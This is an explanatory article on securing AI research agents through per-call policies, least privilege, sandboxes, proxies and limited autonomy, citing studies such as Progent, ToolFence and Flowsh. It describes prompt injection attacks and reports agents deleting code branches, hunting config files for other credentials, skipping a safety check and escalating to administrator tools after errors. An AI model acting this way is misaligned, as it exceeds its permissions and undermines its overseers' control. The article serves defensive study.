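# Limiting harm from AI research agents: per-agent permissions, constrained autonomy, isolation and monitoring

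## What research agents do and what access they hold

A research agent is an AI system that plans scientific work and carries it out through tools, taking some steps without a person's approval. Research agents search the literature, write and run analysis code, operate laboratory instruments and delegate work to other agents. They need access to files, networks, passwords, machines and money, and each kind of access also lets them do damage. The people who run research agents limit that damage by checking each action against rules, fixing in advance what an agent may decide alone, separating agents from one another, and watching closely enough to stop a run. Much of this approach comes from computer security, where the central ideas date from the 1970s. Research agents add a new component, a language model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

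### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as a search, a program or an instrument command. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If the conversation grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

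The model can affect files, instruments and anything else outside it only through the harness or a tool that the harness calls, so software can inspect an action before it happens. What the model receives is harder to control. Tool results enter the same prompt as the instructions, so the model produces its next action from text that may include the contents of a web page, a data file or another agent's message.

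Scientific agents usually add components to this loop. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers, describes a typical design with a planner that splits a question into tasks, a memory, a set of possible actions and a verifier. The verifier checks whether results are accurate and scientifically plausible. This check is not a safety control, because an accurate result can come from an action that nobody authorised.

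### Three agents on one project

In an invented example, a university chemistry group wants a catalyst that breaks down a textile dye in waste water, and it uses three agents to find one. The literature agent searches journals and databases and writes notes on promising catalysts. The analysis agent reads the notes, fits a statistical model to the results so far and proposes the next batch of mixtures. The instrument agent turns that proposal into commands for a liquid handler, which prepares the samples, and a chromatograph, which measures how much dye is left. The new measurements go back to the analysis agent, and the cycle repeats.

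| | Literature agent | Analysis agent | Instrument agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Reads the project brief, writes notes | Reads notes and measurements, writes code and proposals | Reads proposals, writes measurements |
| Network | Open web | Computing cluster and a software library site | Laboratory network only |
| Credentials | Library login | Cluster account | Key to the instrument queue |
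| Instruments | None | None | Liquid handler, chromatograph |
| Budget | $50 a day in fees | 200 processor-hours a day | 48 samples a day |

The instrument agent resembles an agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) that can propose measurements, but separate laboratory services must authorise each one before it runs.

The literature agent reads whatever strangers have published but cannot start a machine, while the instrument agent can waste reagents or ruin equipment but never reads from the open web. The analysis agent links the two, because it reads notes derived from the web and writes proposals that become physical actions. All three also share files. The separation in the table therefore holds only as long as no agent can use another's access or pass on bad material that the next agent trusts.

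### Research agents in use in 2026

Many research agents work entirely on computers. Ren and colleagues describe, for example, CellVoyager, which explores data on gene activity in single cells and revises its plan based on the results of its code, and GeneGPT, which queries public genetics databases. Agents like these need data, computing time and permission to run code they have just written. Their failures mostly affect information. They might leak a patient record, delete a dataset or produce a false finding that other people build on.

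Other agents operate instruments. Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023, had four commands: search the web, run Python code, read documentation and run an experiment. Only the last acted on the physical world. Later systems have more physical access. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a robotic platform that carried out titrations and weighed solids, running for up to eight hours without human intervention. The agent in *Owl-AuraID 1.0* (2026) operates microscopes and spectrometers through the manufacturers' graphical software, because many instruments have no open programming interface. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, staff are moving agents from demonstrations into routine use, and their planned hub would connect agents to logbooks, instruments, analysis software and supercomputers.

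AI companies use agents for AI research, and OpenAI has published the most about the scale. On September 6, 2026, the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that the heaviest users' agents cost more than $7,000 a day, and that experiments per researcher in mid-August were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says people still set the priorities, which fits its usage data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that agents contributed to implementation and experiments but still rarely did high-level planning.

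Agents inside an AI company can reach valuable code, credentials and computing systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent, lists internal incidents in which agents deleted remote code branches, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted to change a live database. A more serious breach in 2026 began in OpenAI's research environment.

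### Four sources of harm

A malicious user is the most familiar source of harm. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* that such a user can avoid asking for anything openly dangerous by requesting harmless-looking components one at a time and combining them later. Checks on single actions do poorly here because each action may be legitimate on its own and the user's permissions are genuine.

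In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads hostile text from an outside source and wrongly treats it as an instruction. For example, the literature agent might open a web page with a sentence, written for AI systems, that asks for the project's unpublished notes. The chemistry group may never see the sentence. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he worried more about prompt injection than about agents that do damage by accident.

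Agents have to act on some of what they read, so making them ignore all of it can't solve prompt injection. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent could not learn to use a tool if the tool's documentation didn't change its behaviour. Similarly, a paper that recommends filtering the samples first should affect an analysis agent's plan. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful guidance from an injection by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where text came from. The researchers also collect 11 real attacks on agent products, including Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, in which the attackers needed no sophisticated technical tools.

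An agent can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. In the chemistry group, an instrument agent could similarly mistake another team's sample tray for its own.

Finally, an agent may understand its task but pursue it by forbidden means. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other credentials. Another agent failed a safety check before a software release and retried with an option that skipped the check. The company calls this behaviour overeager. It treats misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, as a separate category, and said when it published the post that it did not see this in practice. Permission designers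 can treat the two alike, because both lead to actions that nobody authorised.

Anthropic concludes that the defence is to block the action, whatever its cause. This is right for the cases on its list, which all assume a well-meaning user. It is less helpful against a malicious user, because that user will have authorised the action and it will pass a check for user authorisation.

### Why a written rule does not enforce itself

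The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "use only chemicals on the approved list", but the model receives it as text alongside all the other text. Codex both states limits and enforces them. Its harness sends the model a message describing which folders it may write to and whether it has network access. Separately, a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, restricts what shell commands can do even if the model disregards the message. But as Bolin notes, this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, and if a supplier has not built any, the written rule is the only limit.

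Training a model to obey a rule does not guarantee that it will. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a model trained never to do something will refrain only with a certain probability, which depends on its inputs and the surrounding context. They compare this with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that stops a computer from running stored data as a program, which nobody would rely on for memory protection if it worked only most of the time. If a rule holds in 99% of the cases that test it, and an agent meets 300 such cases independent of one another, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker can raise the chance further by searching for wording that makes the model break the rule.

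Written rules are still useful because they reduce the number of bad attempts, and an agent that has been told its limits wastes less time on actions that will be blocked. But rules cannot be the final safeguard where equipment or people are at risk. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), who run the agents at the Advanced Photon Source, write in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*: "Do not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries."

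### Least privilege and the enforcement point

Least privilege is the principle that each agent holds only the access its current task needs. It helps against all four sources of harm, since an agent cannot misuse access it does not have. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access to the project or to the user's browser session.

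The principle is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent's needs become clear only when someone gives it a task, and they change with the next request. If the user now asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent no longer needs the comment box, and it may need to read a second issue that the first one mentions. A person or program has to work out the new permissions when the agent's prompt already contains text from strangers.

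Applying permissions requires a policy, which is a rule that maps a proposed action and its circumstances to allow, deny or ask a person. Every action must pass through an enforcement point, a component outside the model that applies the policy. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a legitimate user who wrote programs to seize control of the machine. The report recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix of users against resources, similar to the table of the three agents above.

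The panel required a checking mechanism that is tamper-proof, that the system invokes every time, and that is small enough to analyse and test completely. By these standards it rejected GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, which suspended its memory checks while doing certain work for users and ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A language model would fare worse, because text it reads can alter its behaviour and nobody can test it completely. The enforcement point therefore belongs outside the model. Anderson also warned that testers who fail to break into a system have learned only that its security is unknown, which applies to every attack experiment on agents since.

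Where in the system the check happens also matters. An enforcement point can evaluate a command like "run approved method 7 on tray 3", but it can do little with "click at this spot on the screen", the kind of action an agent like Owl-AuraID produces. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one solution for web browsing, a sandbox called ceLLMate. It applies its policies to the messages the browser sends to the website rather than to the clicks, because the meaning of an action is visible in those messages.

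### From the 2024 proposal to working controls

In February 2024, Tang and colleagues raised most of these concerns about science in particular in a paper on the risks of scientific agents. They proposed using three kinds of safeguard together, because harm could start with the user, the agent or its surroundings. Human regulation meant licensing users, auditing their logs and reviewing the ethics of projects. Agent alignment meant training models to recognise scientific hazards and to act as their users intend. Agent regulation meant controlling tools, with measures including predefined safety checks, trials in simulated laboratories and, for critical tools, approval by a committee of experts.

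The paper found little of this in place. ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, screened requests for hazardous chemicals, and the CLAIRify system restricted how a robot handled vials, but few projects limited the actions an agent could take. Safety tests such as SciMT-Safety measured whether a model refused malicious requests, so they did not cover accidents an agent might cause during legitimate work. The paper presents an argument and a classification, and does not test its claims by attacking existing systems.

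In September 2025, Tang, Jin and colleagues published a revised version, *Risks of AI scientists*, in *Nature Communications*. They added graduated autonomy, under which an agent starts with well-understood, low-risk tasks and receives more freedom as it meets safety targets. They still judged existing safeguards incomplete and conceded that thorough checks slow the work down.

Most of what engineers have built since then falls under agent regulation. Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write its plan as a program, so that standard security analysis can trace where data would go. Anthropic's auto mode has a second model review riskier actions before they run. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It still makes mistakes, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human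 review on high-stakes infrastructure. The laboratory system in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* includes a more traditional control, a list of approved methods.

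## Rules checked on every tool call

An enforcement point needs a policy that can tell a harmless action from a harmful one even when both use the same tool. A granular policy bases its decision on five things: the agent, the tool, the arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool), the task, and the current state of the system. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for tool-using agents, writes the decision as a mathematical function. With the agent and the task as separate inputs, it becomes:

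decision = D(agent, tool, arguments, task, state), where the decision is allow, deny or ask a person

State means facts the agent cannot alter, such as the time of day or the number of samples it has run. Ordinary software evaluates the function, so the same inputs always produce the same decision.

### Why a list of allowed tools is too coarse

The simplest policy is a list of the tools each agent may call. It stops an agent that should only summarise messages from sending money, but it doesn't stop an attacker from getting an agent to misuse a tool on the list. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, while hostile text elsewhere supplies a different account number. The agent sends the right amount to the wrong recipient, and the list allows it because the payment tool is permitted.

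Li and colleagues measured how much each additional check helps on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. Checking only the tool let through 89.3% of unauthorised calls. This fell to 84.5% when they also checked where the argument values came from, to 45.2% when they added a check on the stage of the task, and to 6.0% when they also limited the number of uses. No version refused a legitimate call. However, the researchers had expanded the test with wrong-stage and repeated calls of their own, so the two largest drops partly reflect how many they added.

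Whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the user asked for. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. One skill tracks a user's work sessions. When the user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the skill also directs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for it.

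SkillScope counts an action as over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or the task can succeed without it. To test whether the task needs an action, it runs the skill with and without that action, and a language model judges whether the run without it still meets the user's goal. It found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or about 10%. It then rewrote skills so that these actions run only when the task calls for them. This cut the number of over-privileged actions in test runs by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in the test still succeeded. However, some of these restrictions are sentences in the skill's instruction file, so they depend on the agent obeying them.

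### A policy for the instrument agent

In the chemistry group, the instrument agent has a tool called run_method, which takes a method number, a tray and a number of samples. Today's task is to measure a batch of catalysts in tray 3 with method 7. The laboratory's booking system, which the agent cannot edit, records who owns each tray and how many samples the agent has run. A short policy could look like this:

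```
Agent: instrument agent
Task: measure the catalyst batch

1. DENY   run_method  if the tray belongs to another project
2. ASK    run_method  if samples run today + samples requested > 48
3. ALLOW  run_method  if method = 7 and tray = 3
4. DENY   everything else
```

The enforcement point reads the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. Suppose the agent has run 20 samples today and requests method 7 on tray 3 with 24 samples. The tray belongs to the group and the total would be 44, so rule 3 is the first to match, and the instrument starts. The agent then requests method 7 with four samples on tray 5, which belongs to another team, so rule 1 refuses the call. A tool list would have allowed both calls. If the agent got stuck in a loop and repeated its first request, the total would reach 68 and rule 2 would send the call to a person.

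Even without rule 1, rules 3 and 4 would have refused tray 5. But rule 3 changes with every task, and someone may write it too broadly, while rule 1 belongs to the laboratory and stays in place. For the same reason, *Agentao* puts fixed safety checks ahead of ordinary rules, so that a broad permission cannot override the checks.

### Progent: rules that a model writes and a solver checks

People can write rule 1 once, but if they had to write a new rule 3 for every request, they would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. A language model can write the task rules instead, if something checks its work. Christodorescu and colleagues called for policy languages precise enough for software to work out how a new policy changes an agent's privileges. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this.

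A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids the call, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum number or a list of permitted recipients. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and then the allowing ones, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, Progent stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the agent can try another way. The researchers used error messages in their experiments.

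Before the agent starts, a language model writes Progent's first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, without having seen any outside text. But some tasks' requirements become clear only during the work. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the list requires reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack. Progent therefore lets the model revise the policy after a tool call. The model first decides, without seeing the call's result, whether the call could justify a change. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if the answer is yes.

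The result may contain an attack, so Progent does not trust the proposal. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical formula holds for all possible values, makes this comparison. If the new policy would allow even one additional call, it needs approval. For the instrument agent, changing "any tray in our project" to "tray 3" would take effect at once, and adding tray 5 would not. The researchers call this property monotonic confinement, because the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals.

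On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the remaining ASB failures, the attacker's tool had a name and description similar to a legitimate tool's, so the model allowed it. The researchers also injected text that asked the policy-writing model to permit more tools, which raised the attack success rate only slightly.

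The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver never stopped one and these figures do not measure its protection. The low rates show that GPT-4o, the model they used, usually wrote sensible policies. Without later changes, the first policy brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. The rate fell to 0% with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed this reviewer would always notice a malicious recipient. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so reviewing them would take little time in tasks like these.

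Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, in which false information leads the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. The laboratory equivalent would be a fabricated paper that causes the analysis agent to propose a useless but permitted mixture.

### ToolFence: which arguments carry authority

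ToolFence checks more closely where argument values come from. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of capabilities. Each capability specifies a tool, its effect (such as reading, communicating or spending money), a maximum number of uses and a rule for every argument. This model receives only the request and operator-reviewed tool descriptions, so a hostile description from a tool supplier cannot influence it.

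ToolFence sorts the arguments into three types:

- A **sensitive** argument must match a value in the user's request or in a trusted record. The recipient of a payment is one example.
- A **derived** argument must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool, such as an account number in the bill that the user named.
- A **free** argument carries no authority, and the agent can choose it.

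For the instrument agent, the tray would be a sensitive argument and a comment in the run log would be a free argument. The number of samples could be derived from the analysis agent's proposal.

Ordinary software then checks each call for a matching capability, correct argument values and remaining uses. Outside text can supply a value for a derived argument but cannot create a capability. If a legitimate step is missing, the agent can request it, and a second isolated model decides whether the task needs it. If the model approves, the software checks the call again before it runs.

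Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks, including MCPTox, which hides attacks in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB, which spreads each attack over many steps of a long task. The table lists ToolFence's results with the model Qwen3-max next to Progent's.

| System | Benchmark | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
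| Progent | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence | ASB | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| ToolFence | MCPTox | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

The table cannot show which system is better, because the two teams used different models and attacks. Li and colleagues did not compare ToolFence with Progent, but they did compare it with CaMeL, the design in which an agent writes its plan as a program. Both ToolFence and CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack, but CaMeL completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks. It also took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 1.63 times for ToolFence.

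The researchers also removed parts of ToolFence one at a time, using ASB and the model Llama3.3-70B. Without the checks on argument values, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the ability to request missing steps, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the fixed rules blocked steps the tasks needed. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence.

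The AgentLAB result is the most worrying for research agents, because they work on long tasks and read a great deal. Attackers scattered instructions over several records so that a harmful action looked like a necessary part of the work, and the reviewing model sometimes granted an overly broad permission. ToolFence also failed on a banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The check passed because the account number came from the user.

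### Enforcement outside the agent's process

In both systems, software outside the agent's model decides whether to allow each tool call, but that software can still run in the same process as the rest of the agent. Progent can run either as a library inside the agent's program or as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools. The library can check every tool, including built-in ones, but code that the agent runs in the same process might be able to tamper with it. The proxy is harder to tamper with but misses calls to built-in tools that don't pass through it. Anderson's 1972 requirements for a reference monitor rule out both tampering and missed calls.

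*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that also holds the password or access token for the service behind it. The agent never has this credential, so it cannot contact the service directly. The platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, so an agent cannot claim to be another one with more access. The data owner sets the maximum permissions, and each agent's separate policy can only reduce them, so the proxy denies a call if either policy denies it. The proxy can also narrow a search before it runs and remove protected fields from the answer before the agent sees them.

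The researchers, who work at the software company Redpanda, tested the proxy with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business record systems. They ran 3,621 trials across all configurations and counted a failure when protected data reached the model or its final answer, or when the agent made a forbidden change. Agents with six written data-handling rules in their prompt failed in 57.6% of trials, compared with 0.2% for agents with the same rules and the proxy. When the researchers weighted each group of related tasks equally, the proxy reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points.

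The written rules affected the agents' answers much more than their actions. Exact protected values appeared in 3.7% of final answers with the rules, compared with 27.5% without them. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%, and forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of trials still failed when a second model reviewed the agent's answers, because the reviewer saw each answer only after the agent had read the data or made the change.

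With the proxy, the share of requests that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of this drop was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks included a request that the policy was supposed to deny or hold. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

A few leaks remained even though every call obeyed the rules. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another, an agent searched a hidden email field for different strings and learned its contents from the number of matching records. Checking each call separately cannot catch what an agent infers from several permitted answers.

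### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

Policies would be less necessary if agents chose the suitable tool with the fewest privileges by themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. Each of the benchmark's 544 simulated scenarios has three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The benchmark measures how often an agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

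Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Even the careful models used high-privilege tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but used one in 35 after trying two low-privilege tools. In one example, an agent trying to enrol a student on a course was told that the service was briefly unavailable and that it should retry. Instead of retrying, it used an administrator tool that skipped the enrolment checks. Research agents will often face this situation because laboratory equipment and computing clusters frequently produce temporary errors.

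Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from using unnecessary privileges. One such method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a separate safety test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessary privileges rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Prompting models to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry before escalating helped at first, but less so once tools began to fail.

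Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of good tool choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for finishing with low-privilege tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell to 27.0%, and two smaller Qwen models reached 39.7% and 18.9%. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use fell by at most about 4%. In both training and the test, however, the low-privilege tools failed once and then worked. The models may be more likely to switch to a higher-privilege tool when a low-privilege one stays broken for an hour. Even a rate of 18.9% is far too high where a wrong choice could damage equipment.

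### Nobody can write all the rules

A policy that denies by default avoids one objection to rule-based control, that nobody can foresee everything an agent might do. Its writers list what the task needs instead of everything that could go wrong. But they still have to turn human instructions into conditions that software can check. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how hard that is by analysing the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for AI agents.

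These files contained 1,361 rules. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as explaining a change before making it, and software that watches an agent's actions cannot enforce those. Of the rest, only 26.4% contained all the information needed to enforce them. Most of the others depended on details of the project. For example, enforcing "Run the full test suite before committing" requires knowing which command runs the tests. About 16% of all the rules also required a record of earlier events. For a laboratory rule such as "calibrate the balance before weighing", the enforcement point would need both the command that calibrates the balance and a record of whether it ran.

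Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent fill in the missing details, because it has already read the project files. People or a separate program set the main safety rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself but cannot weaken the ones it inherits. In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, an agent wrote safety rules in advance and the system then enforced them. This prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. Denying by default could block more, but it would leave more tasks unfinished, as happened with ToolFence when its agents could not request missing steps.

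### A model that writes rules can get them wrong

When a model writes policies, its mistakes are easy to miss because a faulty rule can look normal. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote each policy in a single attempt. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% failed to forbid it correctly. Of those meant to make access depend on ownership, 60% left that condition out. A typical error turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. In the chemistry group, the same error would turn "our tray" into any tray.

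Checking a policy's grammar does not help much. *Reparo* (2026) used a validator's error messages to repair policies written by models, and 99–100% of them became valid. But a valid policy can still grant the wrong access. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) checked meaning by asking a model whether the original sentence states the extracted rule. This caught 94.6% of 650 deliberately inserted errors. Together with simpler automatic checks, it found 26 of 31 real errors and sent about a tenth of the sentences for review. Adding a second model as a judge left four real errors undetected.

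Four undetected errors could still be enough for an attacker. Progent's solver would not find them either, because it compares a new policy only with the previous one. If the first policy lets the instrument agent use any tray, the solver will accept every later version that is equally broad. Fixed rules written by people, like rule 1 in the chemistry group's policy or the data owner's maximum permissions, limit the damage from such a mistake, but they can also be wrong. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that automatic checks can find conflicting rules but not a rule that fails to express what the organisation wanted. It makes sense for people to write and test a few fixed limits and for models to write the narrower rules inside them.

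### One shell tool can do almost anything

The hardest objection to these checks is that an agent can get around them through the shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. A policy can limit who a payment tool pays, but a shell command is a single piece of text that may start a script, which may start other programs. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is forbidden to commit code before running the tests. If it puts the commit command in a script and runs the script, the tool call contains only the script's name. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found a similar gap in Gemini's and Claude's coding agents, whose file-access controls applied only to particular tools, so shell commands could bypass them.

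Removing the shell is the best solution where the work permits it. The instrument agent needs only a few specific commands, so it should have no shell. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading copies of a protected file. A policy can express this rule exactly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, but only approximately if the agent has a general shell. However, most of the analysis agent's work requires running code it has just written.

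For such agents, one option is to inspect each command before it runs. *CARE* (2026) does this with fixed rules and consults a language model only in borderline cases. But Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, argue that nobody can reliably predict a command's effects from its text, because those effects depend on the files and programs present when it runs. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox and checks what it does. It records which files and websites the command reads, keeps any file changes in a temporary layer, and applies them only if the policy permits. It checks network requests before sending them, because nobody can take back data once another computer has received it.

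Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. In a separate test of Flowsh without approvals, none of the 19 prompt injection cases succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. ActPlane works inside the operating system's kernel and slowed computers by 1.9% to 8.4%. In its test, it dealt with two to three times as many rule violations as the alternatives, which included checks on tool calls.

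Both systems monitor only the computer they run on. If the analysis agent submits a job to the computing cluster, Flowsh can check the request but not what the job does when it runs, so the cluster needs its own enforcement point. ActPlane's rules can also miss an action if a different program performs it. For example, a rule that blocks the standard Git program does not block a substitute written by the agent, although ActPlane can still detect the substitute's file changes and network connections.

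Browsers raise the same difficulty, which ceLLMate avoids by checking the browser's messages instead of the agent's clicks. Software that controls a microscope through a graphical window may not send any messages that a policy could read. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot yet handle agents that work by clicking, and they suggest limiting clicks to an approved region of the screen. For an instrument, that would keep the agent away from some buttons, but it would not check the values it types before pressing "start".

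## How much an agent may decide without a person

Some tool calls should go to a person for approval because no fixed rule determines whether to allow them. An agent's permissions are the actions it can take, with or without approval, and its autonomy is the subset it can take without approval.

An agent can have wide permissions and little autonomy, or the reverse. Suppose the chemistry group's instrument agent may run any method on any tray in the laboratory, but a chemist has to approve each run. One careless approval could still ruin another team's samples. Now suppose the agent may run only method 7 on tray 3, up to 48 samples, but can work all night without asking. Even if nobody is watching, it can waste at most 48 of the group's own samples. The second arrangement is constrained autonomy, in which an agent may act without approval inside limits that a person has set and the agent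 cannot change.

Some products, such as Codex, already have one setting for what the sandbox permits and another for when the agent must ask for approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

### Ways to limit autonomy

| Limit | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The agent can look at data and instrument status but change nothing | It can still read secrets |
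| Approval per action | A person confirms each action that changes something | People stop reading the requests |
| Approval per campaign | A person approves a goal and its limits once, and software checks later actions against them | A mistake in the limits affects the whole campaign |
| Budget | The agent stops after a fixed number of samples, processor-hours or dollars | Harmful actions may cost little |
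| Expiry | Permission ends at a set time or with the task | Work that overruns has to wait for renewal |
| Emergency stop | A person or program blocks all further actions | Someone has to notice the problem, and the damage so far remains |

### One approval for a whole campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published by a University of Toronto group in November 2026, describes a chemistry experiment that combined several of these limits. The researchers wanted to know which oxidant best turns p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into 4,4′-dimethylazobenzene, one of a family of compounds used in dyes. They filled 28 wells of a plate by hand, with six oxidant systems at four concentrations each and four controls. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 chose the order in which a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument measured the wells. It also interpreted the results and could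 repeat failed measurements.

The agent drafted its own limits from the researcher's instructions. The draft covered the objective, the metric for comparing wells, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent could use. The researcher could approve or deny the draft using buttons on a card. One approval applied to the whole campaign, but the researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could run anything.

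Each request to measure a well then went through four sets of checks:

1. Software in the agent's own process checked the request against the approved limits and method, and confirmed that the execution switch was on and the emergency stop was off.
2. The laboratory's record system confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to one of the researcher's projects, and it created a measurement record.
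3. A service on the instrument's computer reserved the instrument and checked its condition, the length of its queue and the laboratory's list of approved methods.
4. Immediately after submission, software checked the instrument's status to catch runs that had failed to start.

In the paper's description, only the first set covers the budget and the list of wells. Those two limits therefore depend on software that runs in the agent's process, where it is easier to tamper with.

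The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason for refusal | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not turned on agent execution | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

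The agent responded sensibly to these refusals. When the execution switch was off, for example, it posted its request in the project's shared chat and left the decision to the researcher. But none of the 12 refusals involved an unapproved method or an overspent budget, because the agent never tried either. The experiment shows that the checks prevent collisions and duplicate work, but it provides little evidence of how well they would restrain an agent that tried to exceed its limits or an attacker who had taken control of it.

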